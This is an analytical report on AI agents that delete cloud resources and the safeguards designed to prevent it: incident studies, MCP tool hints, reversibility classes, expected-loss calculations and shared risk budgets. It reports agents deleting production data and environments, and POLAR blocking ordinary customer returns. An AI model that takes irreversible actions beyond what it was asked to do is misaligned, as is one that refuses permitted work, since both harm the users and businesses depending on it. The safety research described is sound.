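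Amazon disputed the emphasis, saying the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It also said the event was very limited and affected no other service.

The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a bad action and a badly configured role can allow it. Amazon fairly points out that a person could have done the same, but that doesn't show how likely a person would have been to delete the environment. Nobody had asked Kiro to save money, although the service that went down reports costs.

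### Why savings targets favour deletion

If each of the 200 disks costs $10 a month, deleting them all saves $2,000 a month, and the saving shows up on the next bill. The billing data lists the disk with the customer records at $10, like the others, and doesn't include its value.

Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. A useless disk that the agent keeps appears on the bill every month until somebody asks about it. Deleting the accounts disk looks like a success at first. If the agent deletes it 14 days after its last use, the accountants won't miss it for another 76 days, and by then two monthly reports may have counted the saving. The accountants work in a different department from the people who reported the saving, and they may never connect it to the missing disk.

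The shared setup saved Grigorev $5 to $10 a month, but he lost his course platform for a day and upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his cloud costs.

People without a savings target often keep resources they could delete. An engineer gets blamed for deleting the wrong disk but rarely for an extra $10 a month on the bill, which is probably how a company ends up with 200 unattached disks. That caution is expensive, and companies have good reason to correct it. But an agent told only to cut the bill has no comparable reason to hesitate unless someone includes the possible loss in the information it works from.

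A cost-saving agent may have little information about what a resource is for. *FinOps Agent* (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from IBM Research for FinOps, the practice of managing cloud spending. The records it reads about oversized resources contain a name, the current utilisation, a recommended size and the estimated saving, but no description of the resource's purpose. Its records of proposed actions do have fields for risk and business criticality, but somebody has to fill those in correctly, whereas the saving can be calculated from the bill.

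### Whether cost tools recommend or delete

IBM's prototype can't delete anything. Its six data tools only read information, such as lists of applications, unusual spending and resizing advice. In a sample plan, it then creates a record in ServiceNow, a system companies use to track work, and assigns the riskier changes to the engineers who keep services running.

Even when an agent only recommends actions, the quality of its evidence matters, because the person who receives the recommendation may simply approve it. Vo and colleagues ran the agent ten times with each of five language models, on invented data. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 59% of its data-retrieval tasks but produced a valid ServiceNow record in every run. With the largest Llama model, it completed only 16% and still produced a valid record in 60% of runs. These models are all old now, and newer ones would presumably retrieve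 more, but a valid record would still be a poor measure of whether the advice was right, since the agent can evidently produce one without most of the facts.

Other tools do delete resources. In November 2025 AWS added automation to Compute Optimizer that lets customers set a rule to take a snapshot of an unattached disk and then delete the disk. This software follows fixed rules, and the snapshot makes it much safer than deletion alone. What a general-purpose coding agent such as Claude Code can delete depends on its credential, so a company that wants to know whether its "cost agent" can delete things should check the agent's credential before the product description.

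### How often this happens

Nobody knows the failure rate, and the several collections of incidents that now exist can't be used to calculate it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 92 of them, something went wrong without any attacker, and 87 of those did real harm to somebody.

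Failures that hurt nobody and deletions that a safeguard prevented rarely make the news, so 87 out of 92 does not mean a 95% chance of harm. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents carried out. If they carried out a million, 92 failures would be roughly one in 11,000. If they carried out a billion, it would be one in 11 million. The registry has no information about which is closer.

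The registry's other proportions depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. The registry also lacks adequate information on whether the damage was reversible, so readers can't tell from it how many of the deletions were permanent. Kumar and colleagues disclose these limits and that they work for a company that sells security products for agents.

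In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents and tried to reproduce some of them. Of the 72 that caused harm outside a laboratory, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases). The most common cause was a wrong target (23 cases), meaning that the agent acted on the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount. The DataTalks.Club incident is one of the paper's examples of a wrong target.

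For each replication, Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of the situation and a control that was identical except that it lacked the hazard blamed for the harm. In their version of the Replit deletion, the agent has to fix a bug in an application whose tests use the production database, and running the tests wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Across 108 replications, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. In the ten wrong-target replications, they caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions with the hazard and in no control sessions.

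Those percentages aren't accident rates either, because every session used a situation chosen because it had gone wrong before. But differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%, which supports the idea that the surroundings cause much of the harm.

Agents also caused harm after reading output that showed the hazard. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful sessions, and in none of the 164 did the agent name the hazard before acting. Adding a note after each tool's output helped if the note stated both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. In a selection of the replications that had gone wrong most often, these notes reduced the share of harmful sessions from between 85% and 98% to at most 62%, and to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having a safe alternative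 available made little difference unless the task mentioned it.

This evidence is weakest for the cloud cases. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the cloud versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions with any model. Two commercial coding agents, given an old state file, also did not run `terraform destroy` on production in three attempts each. This is probably because the published reports leave out most of the conversation that led up to the command. It's also possible that current models are less likely to make that mistake, but three attempts per agent are too few to tell.

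*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that counts successes as well as failures, tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 system administration jobs, such as repairing a damaged storage array. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, which here means tidying up after a repair, for example by closing the incident record. The cleanup figure comes from just two of the jobs, in which the agents tended to leave things behind.

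Reviewers using a language model flagged only 27 of 16,511 recorded commands, three of them for destroying files. One agent deleted live data from a working copy of a database, and another wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its group. An unflagged command wasn't necessarily safe, because the published findings don't record every review. Some damage also came from commands that look harmless. In one job, 13 of the 18 combinations at least once opened a damaged database to examine it before saving its log of recent changes. Opening the database first can discard the data needed to repair it.

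None of the 12 jobs used a managed cloud service or asked an agent to save money. A benchmark for the 200-disk problem would need disks that look abandoned but aren't, and would have to count both the useful disks an agent deletes and the useless ones it keeps.

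## Judging whether an action can be undone

Before letting an agent delete any of its 200 disks, the company needs to know which deletions it could reverse. The easiest way to record this is to label each tool once, in advance, so that every application using the tool gets the same information.

### One label per tool

The Model Context Protocol has had labels of this kind since March 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and its author can attach a few yes-or-no hints to each tool. The read-only hint means the tool changes nothing. The destructive hint means the tool's changes may delete or overwrite something; if it is set to no, the tool only adds things. The open-world hint means the tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside things, as a web search does, rather than a closed system such as the agent's memory. If the author leaves these hints blank, applications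 should assume the riskier answer for each.

A destructive action isn't necessarily irreversible. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, contrasts "destructive" only with "additive". Overwriting a file that has a good backup is destructive but easy to reverse, while emailing a customer is additive but can't be undone. Another hint, "idempotent", means that repeating a call has no additional effect. Deleting a disk is idempotent, so a developer could accurately give the delete tool that hint even though the first call destroys the data.

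Applications also can't verify the hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and then use it to delete files, so the protocol requires applications to distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server. According to a post on the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what an application could do with a hint it couldn't rely on. The post recommends using hints to help decide whether to show a warning, and using controls such as sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

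Many servers don't supply useful hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools that servers in the official registry offered over the internet in July 2026. About 74% had at least one hint, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Only 3.1% of the tools were marked as destructive, though the true share could be higher because many developers leave that field blank. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started, 58.8% had no hints.

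In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched servers' source code for tools that really were destructive. They estimate that about 70% of these tools (plausible range 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step in the server. They also traced how 41 applications and developer toolkits handle a tool call by default. In 39 of them, the label made no difference because they either asked the user to confirm anyway or ignored the label.

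Even if every author filled in the hints honestly and every application acted on them, the delete tool would still have one label for all 200 disks. Other tools are even harder to label, because their arguments (the values the agent passes in) change what they do. A database tool that accepts any command can count the rows in a table or drop the table. A file-editing tool may have a preview option that leaves the file unchanged. If the author labels such a tool by its worst use, users get warnings about harmless calls and learn to click through them. If the author labels it by its usual use, users get no warning about the dangerous calls. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the hints' maintainers are considering whether applications should evaluate some hints at each call.

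The hints also have no field for how to reverse an action, who could do it or what it would cost. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that has €1,500 to spend on a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but the flight is non-refundable, and it could not have learned from the hints to book the hotel first.

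### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a more detailed label, which they call a reversibility class. *Revisable by Design* had earlier proposed a similar scheme, which sorted actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can make up for, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data that has no backup. The scheme borrowed from sagas, a 1980s database technique that pairs each step of a long job with another step to make up for it if the job fails. The paper also argued that an agent's tools limit what can be undone. A better model can't recover the only copy of something after an agent deletes it, but a company can replace the delete tool with one that keeps a copy.

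Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
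| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person's approval |

R1 is the hardest class to qualify for because an action must meet all three requirements for exact restoration given at the start of this report: there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

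The same delete operation can fall into several of these classes. Deleting a disk that has no copy is R4. If only an administrator can restore the disk, the deletion is R3. If the agent has confirmed that a complete, up-to-date snapshot exists and that its own credential can build a new disk from it, the deletion can be R1. A strict reader might prefer R2, because the new disk has a different identifier and anything that uses the old one will need changing.

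Suppose the agent mistakenly publishes a customer list stored on the disk, strangers download the list, and the agent then deletes the disk to try to correct the mistake. The disk can still be restored from a snapshot, but the publication is R4 because neither deleting nor restoring the disk gets the list back from the strangers. If a single request published the list and then deleted the disk, the whole request would be R4, because the worst effect determines the class.

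Waghmare and Sufi classify real calls using a registry that gives each tool a base class, set by its broadest effect. Some tools also have an ordered list of rules for narrower cases. A program compares the call's arguments with these rules, and the first match sets the class. For example, a rule can lower a file-editing call to R0 if it asks only for a preview. If no rule matches, the base class applies.

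A rule that lowers the class should describe a specific harmless form of the call. Checking that a dangerous word is missing isn't enough. Even a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can run a function that changes something.

A tool that isn't in the registry gets R4 unless its server is trusted and supplies hints. With trusted hints, a read-only tool gets R0 and any other open-world tool gets R4. A closed-world tool gets R1 if it is additive and R3 if it is destructive. If the server's author marks the disk-deletion tool as destructive and closed-world, every deletion gets R3, which is too lenient for the disk with no copy and too strict for the one with a confirmed snapshot.

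Argument rules don't solve this either, because a delete request contains only the operation and an identifier, not whether the company's account holds a snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let a company lower the class of a call if it declares what it will save before the call, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. If the company's software can't confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead, the original class applies. The classifier does not make the copy or check that it is complete.

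For the storage job, all 200 deletions would start as R4, and each could move to R1 once the agent had confirmed that a snapshot existed. Nobody would have to work out what the disks hold, which is the main advantage of judging reversibility first.

### What the label tests measured

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, and 62% of them are R0. Waghmare and Sufi could compare its labels with the servers' own hints for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118, about a quarter. The hints led to a higher class than the registry's for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Ten tools that the registry labels "irreversible" had hints that mapped to "no effect".

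Disagreement was unavoidable for all 13 comparable R2 tools because the hints cannot express that a further action could make up for the effect. For 61 tools, the disagreement would also have changed whether the agent had to ask permission.

These figures measure how often two sets of labels disagree, and either set could be wrong. Server authors wrote the hints, and Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI. Nobody had independently established the correct class of each tool.

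A review of 150 tools doesn't settle the matter either. The reviewer, Sufi, was one of the two people behind the scheme, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. He rated 148 tools and left two undecided for lack of information. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. An independent reviewer who hadn't seen the AI's suggestions might have agreed with the registry more often or less often.

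The match rate of 51% also depends on which tools were in the sample. The sample had roughly equal numbers of tools from most classes, although R0 is by far the largest class in the registry. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels he reviewed, so weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi agreed with only one of those labels and gave the other 30 tools a higher class. Some of these differences come from assumptions about who might notice a change or who could reverse it. But a company that let its agents act alone on everything labelled R1 would be relying on the labels with the least support.

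Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of the argument rules, and the program returned the expected class every time. They had derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the program applies its rules as written, but not that the rules are correct.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to see where their software would have stopped to ask for approval. The software can take earlier steps into account. For example, once an agent has read some data, a request to an unapproved outside address counts as R4, because the request might send that data out.

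In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action. Their software would have stopped all 29 actions, while a cruder rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have stopped 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have required approval 1,904 times and the cruder rule 1,895 times, so the five classes did not reduce the number of interruptions.

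Measuring accuracy would mean carrying out an action, trying to undo it and comparing the result with the starting point. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a handful of tools, including git's commit command, which saves a set of changes and has the label R1 in the registry. The documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge of two versions of the code, git lost its record that a merge had been in progress.

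Closing a browser tab turned out to have no single answer. After reopening a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, while Safari brought it back only if the page itself had been saving it. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor. The registry labels the operation R3 everywhere. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases because they looked likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often labels are wrong in general, but they do show that a label can be right in one browser and wrong in another. (Running a command in a sandbox first is a way of doing this kind of test on the actual call, and belongs with reviewing each action.)

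### When undoing erases later work

The row that vanished when an agent's table was removed, described at the start of this report, was one of several such results. In another test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work in all four test files.

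Two more careful methods protected the later work. The first restored the saved copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, so it left the mistake in place. The second, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's in all four files. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

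In Git, a common way to undo the last commit is to go back by one. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent's, the command still works as designed, but it removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. Checking which commit was the latest before going back prevented this failure.

For a database, Waghmare and Sufi made the reversal depend on the current value. Suppose an agent changes a price from 40 to 50. The undo command sets the price back to 40 only if it is still 50. If a colleague has since changed it to 45, the command does nothing. This worked as intended in their tests, including when someone had edited other rows in the meantime. But they always made the later change before starting the undo, so they didn't test what happens when both occur at the same time.

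An agent also needs to know whether its original action happened. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that tries to pay an invoice and gets no reply. If it requests a refund but the payment never went through, it has created a new error. If it repeats the payment, it could pay twice. The same problem arises when a disk deletion times out. An agent that assumes the disk is gone may build a replacement while another program is still writing to the original. The agent should check with the provider whether the disk exists before it tries to repair anything.

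### Searching for a way back

Researchers studied reversibility well before language models could take actions such as deleting a disk. In automated planning, a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. The looser definition at the start of this report comes from that field, and it counts an action as reversible if some further actions lead back to the earlier state. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a program should also learn to reset itself, so that it could avoid states it couldn't reliably leave. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise still have reached. Waghmare and Sufi cite both ideas as precedents for their work.

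*POLAR* (October 2026) applies the planning idea to agents that call tools. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool could reverse the change and how completely. When the agent proposes a call, the system searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it, checks any conditions against its record of the current state, and scores each step. The table illustrates the scoring with invented examples about disks.

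| How the step can be reversed | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | Detaching a disk, which attaching it again reverses | w |
| Another tool reverses it if a condition holds | Deleting a disk, if the Recycle Bin will keep it | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it | Deleting a disk that has an older snapshot | w(1 − loss) |
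| Nothing reverses it, or it has effects on outsiders | Deleting a disk that has no copy, or emailing its contents | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and the loss is the fraction that the reversal would fail to recover. The person sets both in advance. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

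Suppose w is 0.95 for rebuilding a disk from a snapshot. If the snapshot is from last night, the person might put the loss at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and the system allows the deletion. If the snapshot is a month old and the loss is 0.30, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.665, and the system refuses.

Scoring a plan by its weakest step lets one irreversible step stop the plan, which seems right, but it ignores how small losses in reversibility add up. A plan with ten steps that each score 0.855 gets 0.855 overall and passes. If each score were an independent chance of recovering from that step, the chance of recovering from all ten would be 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%.

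The scores aren't probabilities, however, and a score of 0.80 is hard to interpret. A reversal that is certain to work but loses a quarter of the data scores 0.75, and so does a perfect reversal that the person is only 75% confident in. The 979 plans that the system approved in one set of records had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), so in practice the cutoff mostly decided which kinds of reversal to accept.

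Unlike a bare label, the system gives people a reason they can check for every decision. When it approves an action, it lists the steps that are supposed to undo it, and when it refuses, it identifies the step that can't be undone. But the system never carries out the recovery steps or fully simulates them, so a mistake in the handwritten entries can produce a convincing recovery plan that doesn't work.

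The tests ran six mostly small models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it completed each task. Average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The two stronger models did worse in five of their six combinations, with the largest drop, 0.24, on the retail tasks.

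Even the gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate test on the airline tasks, *POLAR* compared the full system with a version that was missing most of its entries and so refused nearly every change the agent proposed. Reward rose by 0.080 with the full system and by 0.087 with the stripped-down one. Refusing almost all changes could well improve the results of a weak model that often makes wrong ones.

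Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. The system refused 1,745 calls on record, but nobody labelled which of them would have done damage or which the customer had asked for. On the retail tasks, it most often refused to return or exchange delivered goods, because those actions affect outsiders. It refused 150 returns attempted by one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Returning a parcel is an ordinary request that customers usually don't want to reverse. A return scored zero whatever the parcel was worth, because the formula has no term for how much is at stake.

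## Estimating the loss and deciding when to ask

A disk of old test files and a disk of customer records get the same reversibility score if both have the same kind of snapshot. To choose between deleting a disk, asking about it and leaving it alone, a company also needs to estimate the loss a mistake would cause. Five inputs go into that decision.

| Input | Possible evidence | Figure in the example below |
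|---|---|---|
| Value of the data | The owner's estimate, or the cost of recreating the data | $500,000 if the disk holds the only copy of something important |
| Number of dependants | Jobs, machines and services that use the disk | None |
| Chance that the disk is misidentified as useless | Checks on a sample of similar disks | 0.5%, then 0.1% |
| Chance of recovery | Test restores | Zero without a snapshot, 90% with one |
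| Cost of waiting | The monthly bill | $8 per disk per month |

The expected loss from deleting one disk is p × [(1 − r) × V + D]. Here p is the chance that the company still needs the disk, r is the chance of getting the data back, V is the value of the data and D is the cost of interrupting whatever depends on the disk. Recovery doesn't reduce D, since restoring the data doesn't bring back lost sales.

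*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on models that write and test software, uses a similar list to decide how far to automate an action. It calls reversibility the most important property because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". It also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Keeping an idle disk for another week costs less than $2, so there is nearly always time to ask.

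### The 200 disks in dollars

AWS's general-purpose gp3 disks cost $0.08 per gigabyte per month in Northern Virginia, according to Cloudchipr's *Understanding Amazon EBS Pricing*. If the 200 disks are 100 GB each, they cost $8 a month apiece, and deleting them all saves $19,200 a year.

Suppose for illustration that each of the 200 disks has a 0.5% chance of holding the only copy of data worth $500,000. The expected loss is 200 × 0.005 × $500,000 = $500,000, about 26 times the saving. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

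They may well not be independent. Suppose all 200 depend on one fact, such as whether the agent has the right account's inventory. There is then a 0.5% chance of losing the full $100 million and a 99.5% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is still $500,000.

Deleting one disk saves $96 in a year. That justifies the deletion only if the risk is below 96/500,000, or about 1 in 5,200.

Snapshots make this much easier. They cost $0.05 per gigabyte per month, according to AWS's *Pricing and billing for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots*, so keeping one of every disk for 90 days costs about $3,000. The actual cost is probably lower, since AWS charges for the data in a snapshot, not the size of the disk. If the snapshots recover 90% of the lost data, the figures for the first year are as follows.

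| | 0.5% risk per disk | 0.1% risk per disk |
|---|---|---|
| No snapshots | Loses $480,800 | Loses $80,800 |
| Snapshots for 90 days | Loses $33,800 | Gains $6,200 |

The company benefits overall only if it both improves identification enough to cut the risk to a fifth of its original level and uses snapshots to improve recovery.

The result depends on the one-year horizon. If the company would otherwise pay for the disks for three years, the saving is $57,600, and deleting them with snapshots gains $4,600 even at a 0.5% risk. But the company can avoid both deleting everything today and paying for three years by spending part of the first year finding out what the disks hold.

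The saving from deleting a disk also depends on its type. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS General Purpose Volumes*, customers pay for the data stored on the newer gp3a disks, but for the full size of gp3 disks. Deleting an empty gp3a disk therefore saves almost nothing in storage charges. Most of the saving comes from disks that contain data, where a mistaken deletion could destroy something valuable.

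### When asking is worth the cost

*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks, multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the harm it would do if wrong. It then compares six responses: acting, verifying, trying the action in a sandbox, asking for clarification, asking for approval and doing nothing. The responses differ in their downsides and in the chance of failure that remains.

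The same comparison works for the disks, with only three responses. Suppose asking someone about a disk costs $20 in staff time, and that person catches nine mistakes in ten and never keeps a useless disk. The section on reviewing each action discusses how well people really do. Each deletion saves $81 after the cost of a snapshot. Since the snapshot recovers 90% of losses, a mistake costs $50,000 on average, or $5,000 if someone has also reviewed the deletion.

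| Response | Expected gain at risk p | p = 0.02% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | $81 − $50,000p | $71 | −$169 | −$919 |
| Ask, then delete if approved | $61 − $5,000p | $60 | $36 | −$39 |
| Keep the disk | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent should delete without asking if the risk is below about 1 in 2,250, and ask if it is between that and about 1 in 82. Above that, the permission system should refuse the deletion, because even a good reviewer would miss too much. At a 0.5% risk, asking about all 200 disks turns the loss of $33,800 into a gain of $7,200.

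These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of asking. At $70 per disk, asking is worthwhile only when the risk is between about 0.16% and 0.22%. Above about $73, it is never worthwhile. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) finds the same pattern for a robot that can act on its own diagnosis of a failure or ask a person, who gives a correct answer 80% of the time. With a penalty of 3 units per question, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 59% of the time. At 6 units, the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot below it should ask even if a better program could diagnose the failure.

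Errors can also compound, as when an agent deletes a disk and then rewrites its inventory to match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this compounding in a formula for the share of actions to review. That share is 100% when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review. It is still about a fifth when the harm is only a third of the review cost, because later mistakes compound earlier ones.

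An action with a low expected loss can still carry a small chance of a loss that the company couldn't survive. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $500,000 has an expected cost of only $50, but a small firm might go bankrupt if it happened. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about agents relying on stored information, therefore allows an agent to proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a large loss is below a limit. The agent runs another check only if what it might learn justifies the check.

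*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run networks and computer systems, treats acceptable risk as a setting that each organisation must calibrate, rather than a constant the model can supply. The organisation also has to decide what happens when an input is missing. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that allows an action, refers it to a person or denies it. The gate doesn't allow an action if it has no policy for it or can't get the information it needs. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency shutdown, it denied or referred the action every time. A blank owner tag on a disk should likewise be a reason to ask.

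### Scoring one action or adding them up

Many systems use scores instead of dollars. Shi and colleagues rate an action's risk on the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of reversing the action and the scope of its effects, and use the highest of the three ratings. They then divide a trust score, which reflects the reliability of the agent's information and tools, by this risk. The agent acts if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is middling and is blocked if it is low. The risk score deliberately leaves out likelihood, so it doesn't distinguish a disk that is probably needed from one that almost certainly isn't.

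*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) rates resources on nearly the same properties but takes an average weighted 40% on scope, 40% on irreversibility and 20% on sensitivity. The table gives Muruaga's illustrative ratings, and its last column applies the maximum rule to them.

| Resource or action | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Weighted average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
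| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

Averaging the ratings ranks the production database highest, but taking the maximum ranks it below the email and the customer record. An advantage of the maximum is that mild ratings can't dilute a severe one. A disk rated 1.0 for sensitivity and zero for everything else scores 1.0 by the maximum but only 0.2 by the average.

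When the maximum rule is applied to each call separately, it doesn't account for the combined impact of many calls. Suppose each idle disk gets the same ratings as the calendar entry, so its largest rating is 0.2. If that is low enough for the agent to delete one disk, the agent can delete all 200, because each deletion gets the same score.

Muruaga's system adds up the impact of an agent's actions. Each session starts with a blast-radius budget, and every action uses some of it. If the budget is 1.4 and deleting a disk uses 0.14, the agent can delete ten disks, and the system refuses the eleventh deletion.

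The agent can't get around this by giving the work to a helper. The helper starts with the amount already used, and its ceiling can't be higher than the agent's and is 30% lower by default. If the agent has deleted five disks and used 0.70, the helper's ceiling is 0.98, which leaves 0.28, enough to delete two more disks. Muruaga proves that under these rules an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the one above it.

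The proof compares each agent with its predecessor in a single chain, so it doesn't show how much ten helpers working in parallel could use in total. That depends on whether they share one balance. The budget also covers only one session, so somebody who can start new sessions can presumably get a new budget each time.

Adding up scores between 0 and 1 also makes deleting seven calendar entries (0.98) count for more than deleting the production database (0.88). An agent with a budget of 1.4 could delete the database and still have 0.52 left. Muruaga handles single large actions with a separate impact score, and any action above its threshold needs a single-use approval for that exact action. A company needs both checks, because the impact threshold alone would not stop a series of small losses that add up.

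A budget in dollars avoids the problem with calendar entries. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) deduct from the budget the loss likely to remain after recovery from each action, using a pessimistic estimate instead of the average. They simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to spend up to $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert prompted many of the agents to buy at once. With only the individual limits in place, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget kept every run within the limit but let through only 14% of the purchases that followed the alert.

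Waiting for losses to appear before stopping the agents worked less well. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents once losses reached the limit, total losses slightly exceeded the limit even with instant information, and reached 2.2 times the limit when the information arrived late. The delay would be much worse for the disks, since the accountants might not notice a missing one for 76 days.

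In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the system rejects an action that would exceed the remaining budget and has the agent try a different one. That's reasonable if the alternative is to delete fewer disks, but the system has to count the alternative against the same budget. Otherwise, the agent may find an action that does the same damage but has a lower estimated loss.

### Limits on the number of deletions

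A company that doesn't want to score anything can still limit how many resources a job deletes. Cloud Custodian, an open-source tool that applies rules to cloud accounts, lets users cap the number of resources a rule can affect, the percentage, or both. Cloud Custodian's *Advanced Usage* gives the example of a rule that deletes logs with no new entries for five days. If the rule matches more than 5% of the logs in a region, the tool stops before deleting any.

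If the company has 1,000 disks, the 200 idle ones are 20%, so a 5% limit would stop the job. Such a limit helps catch the bulk mistakes described earlier, such as a script that receives the wrong identifiers or a rule that treats every untagged disk as waste. Limits are easy to set and don't require anyone to know what the disks hold. But unless the author sets a limit, Cloud Custodian acts on everything that matches.

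A limit on the number of deletions doesn't protect the one disk with the customer records, because any sensible limit allows deleting a single disk. At a 0.5% risk per disk, a batch of ten has a 4.9% chance of including a serious loss. The limit also applies to each run separately, so an agent that deletes 40 disks a day stays under 5% every day and finishes all 200 in a week. To prevent that, the company would need to count deletions across runs.

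### When the scores are guesses

All of these numbers are guesses, and they go out of date. The probabilities are especially hard to check. If a company examines all 200 disks and finds that none is needed, it can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate is below about 1.5%. To support a figure of 0.5%, it would need to examine about 600 similar disks and find none needed, and to support 0.1%, about 3,000. Few companies will have that much evidence, even though whether the job in the example made money depended on the 0.1% figure.

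Some conclusions hold even when the estimated loss is wrong. At a 0.5% risk with snapshots, deleting all the disks without review loses money over the year unless the estimate of the expected loss is more than three times too high. The $6,200 gain at 0.1% is much less secure, because it disappears if the expected loss is 62% higher than estimated. A company should rely on the calculation when the savings and the expected loss are far apart, and ask a person when they are close.

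Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the effect of wrong estimates. When the system charged agents half the correct amount, the agents broke the company's limit in 32% of runs, although the recorded balance looked fine. When it charged four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because, although it blocks a lot of work, people notice the blocked work and can correct the charge.

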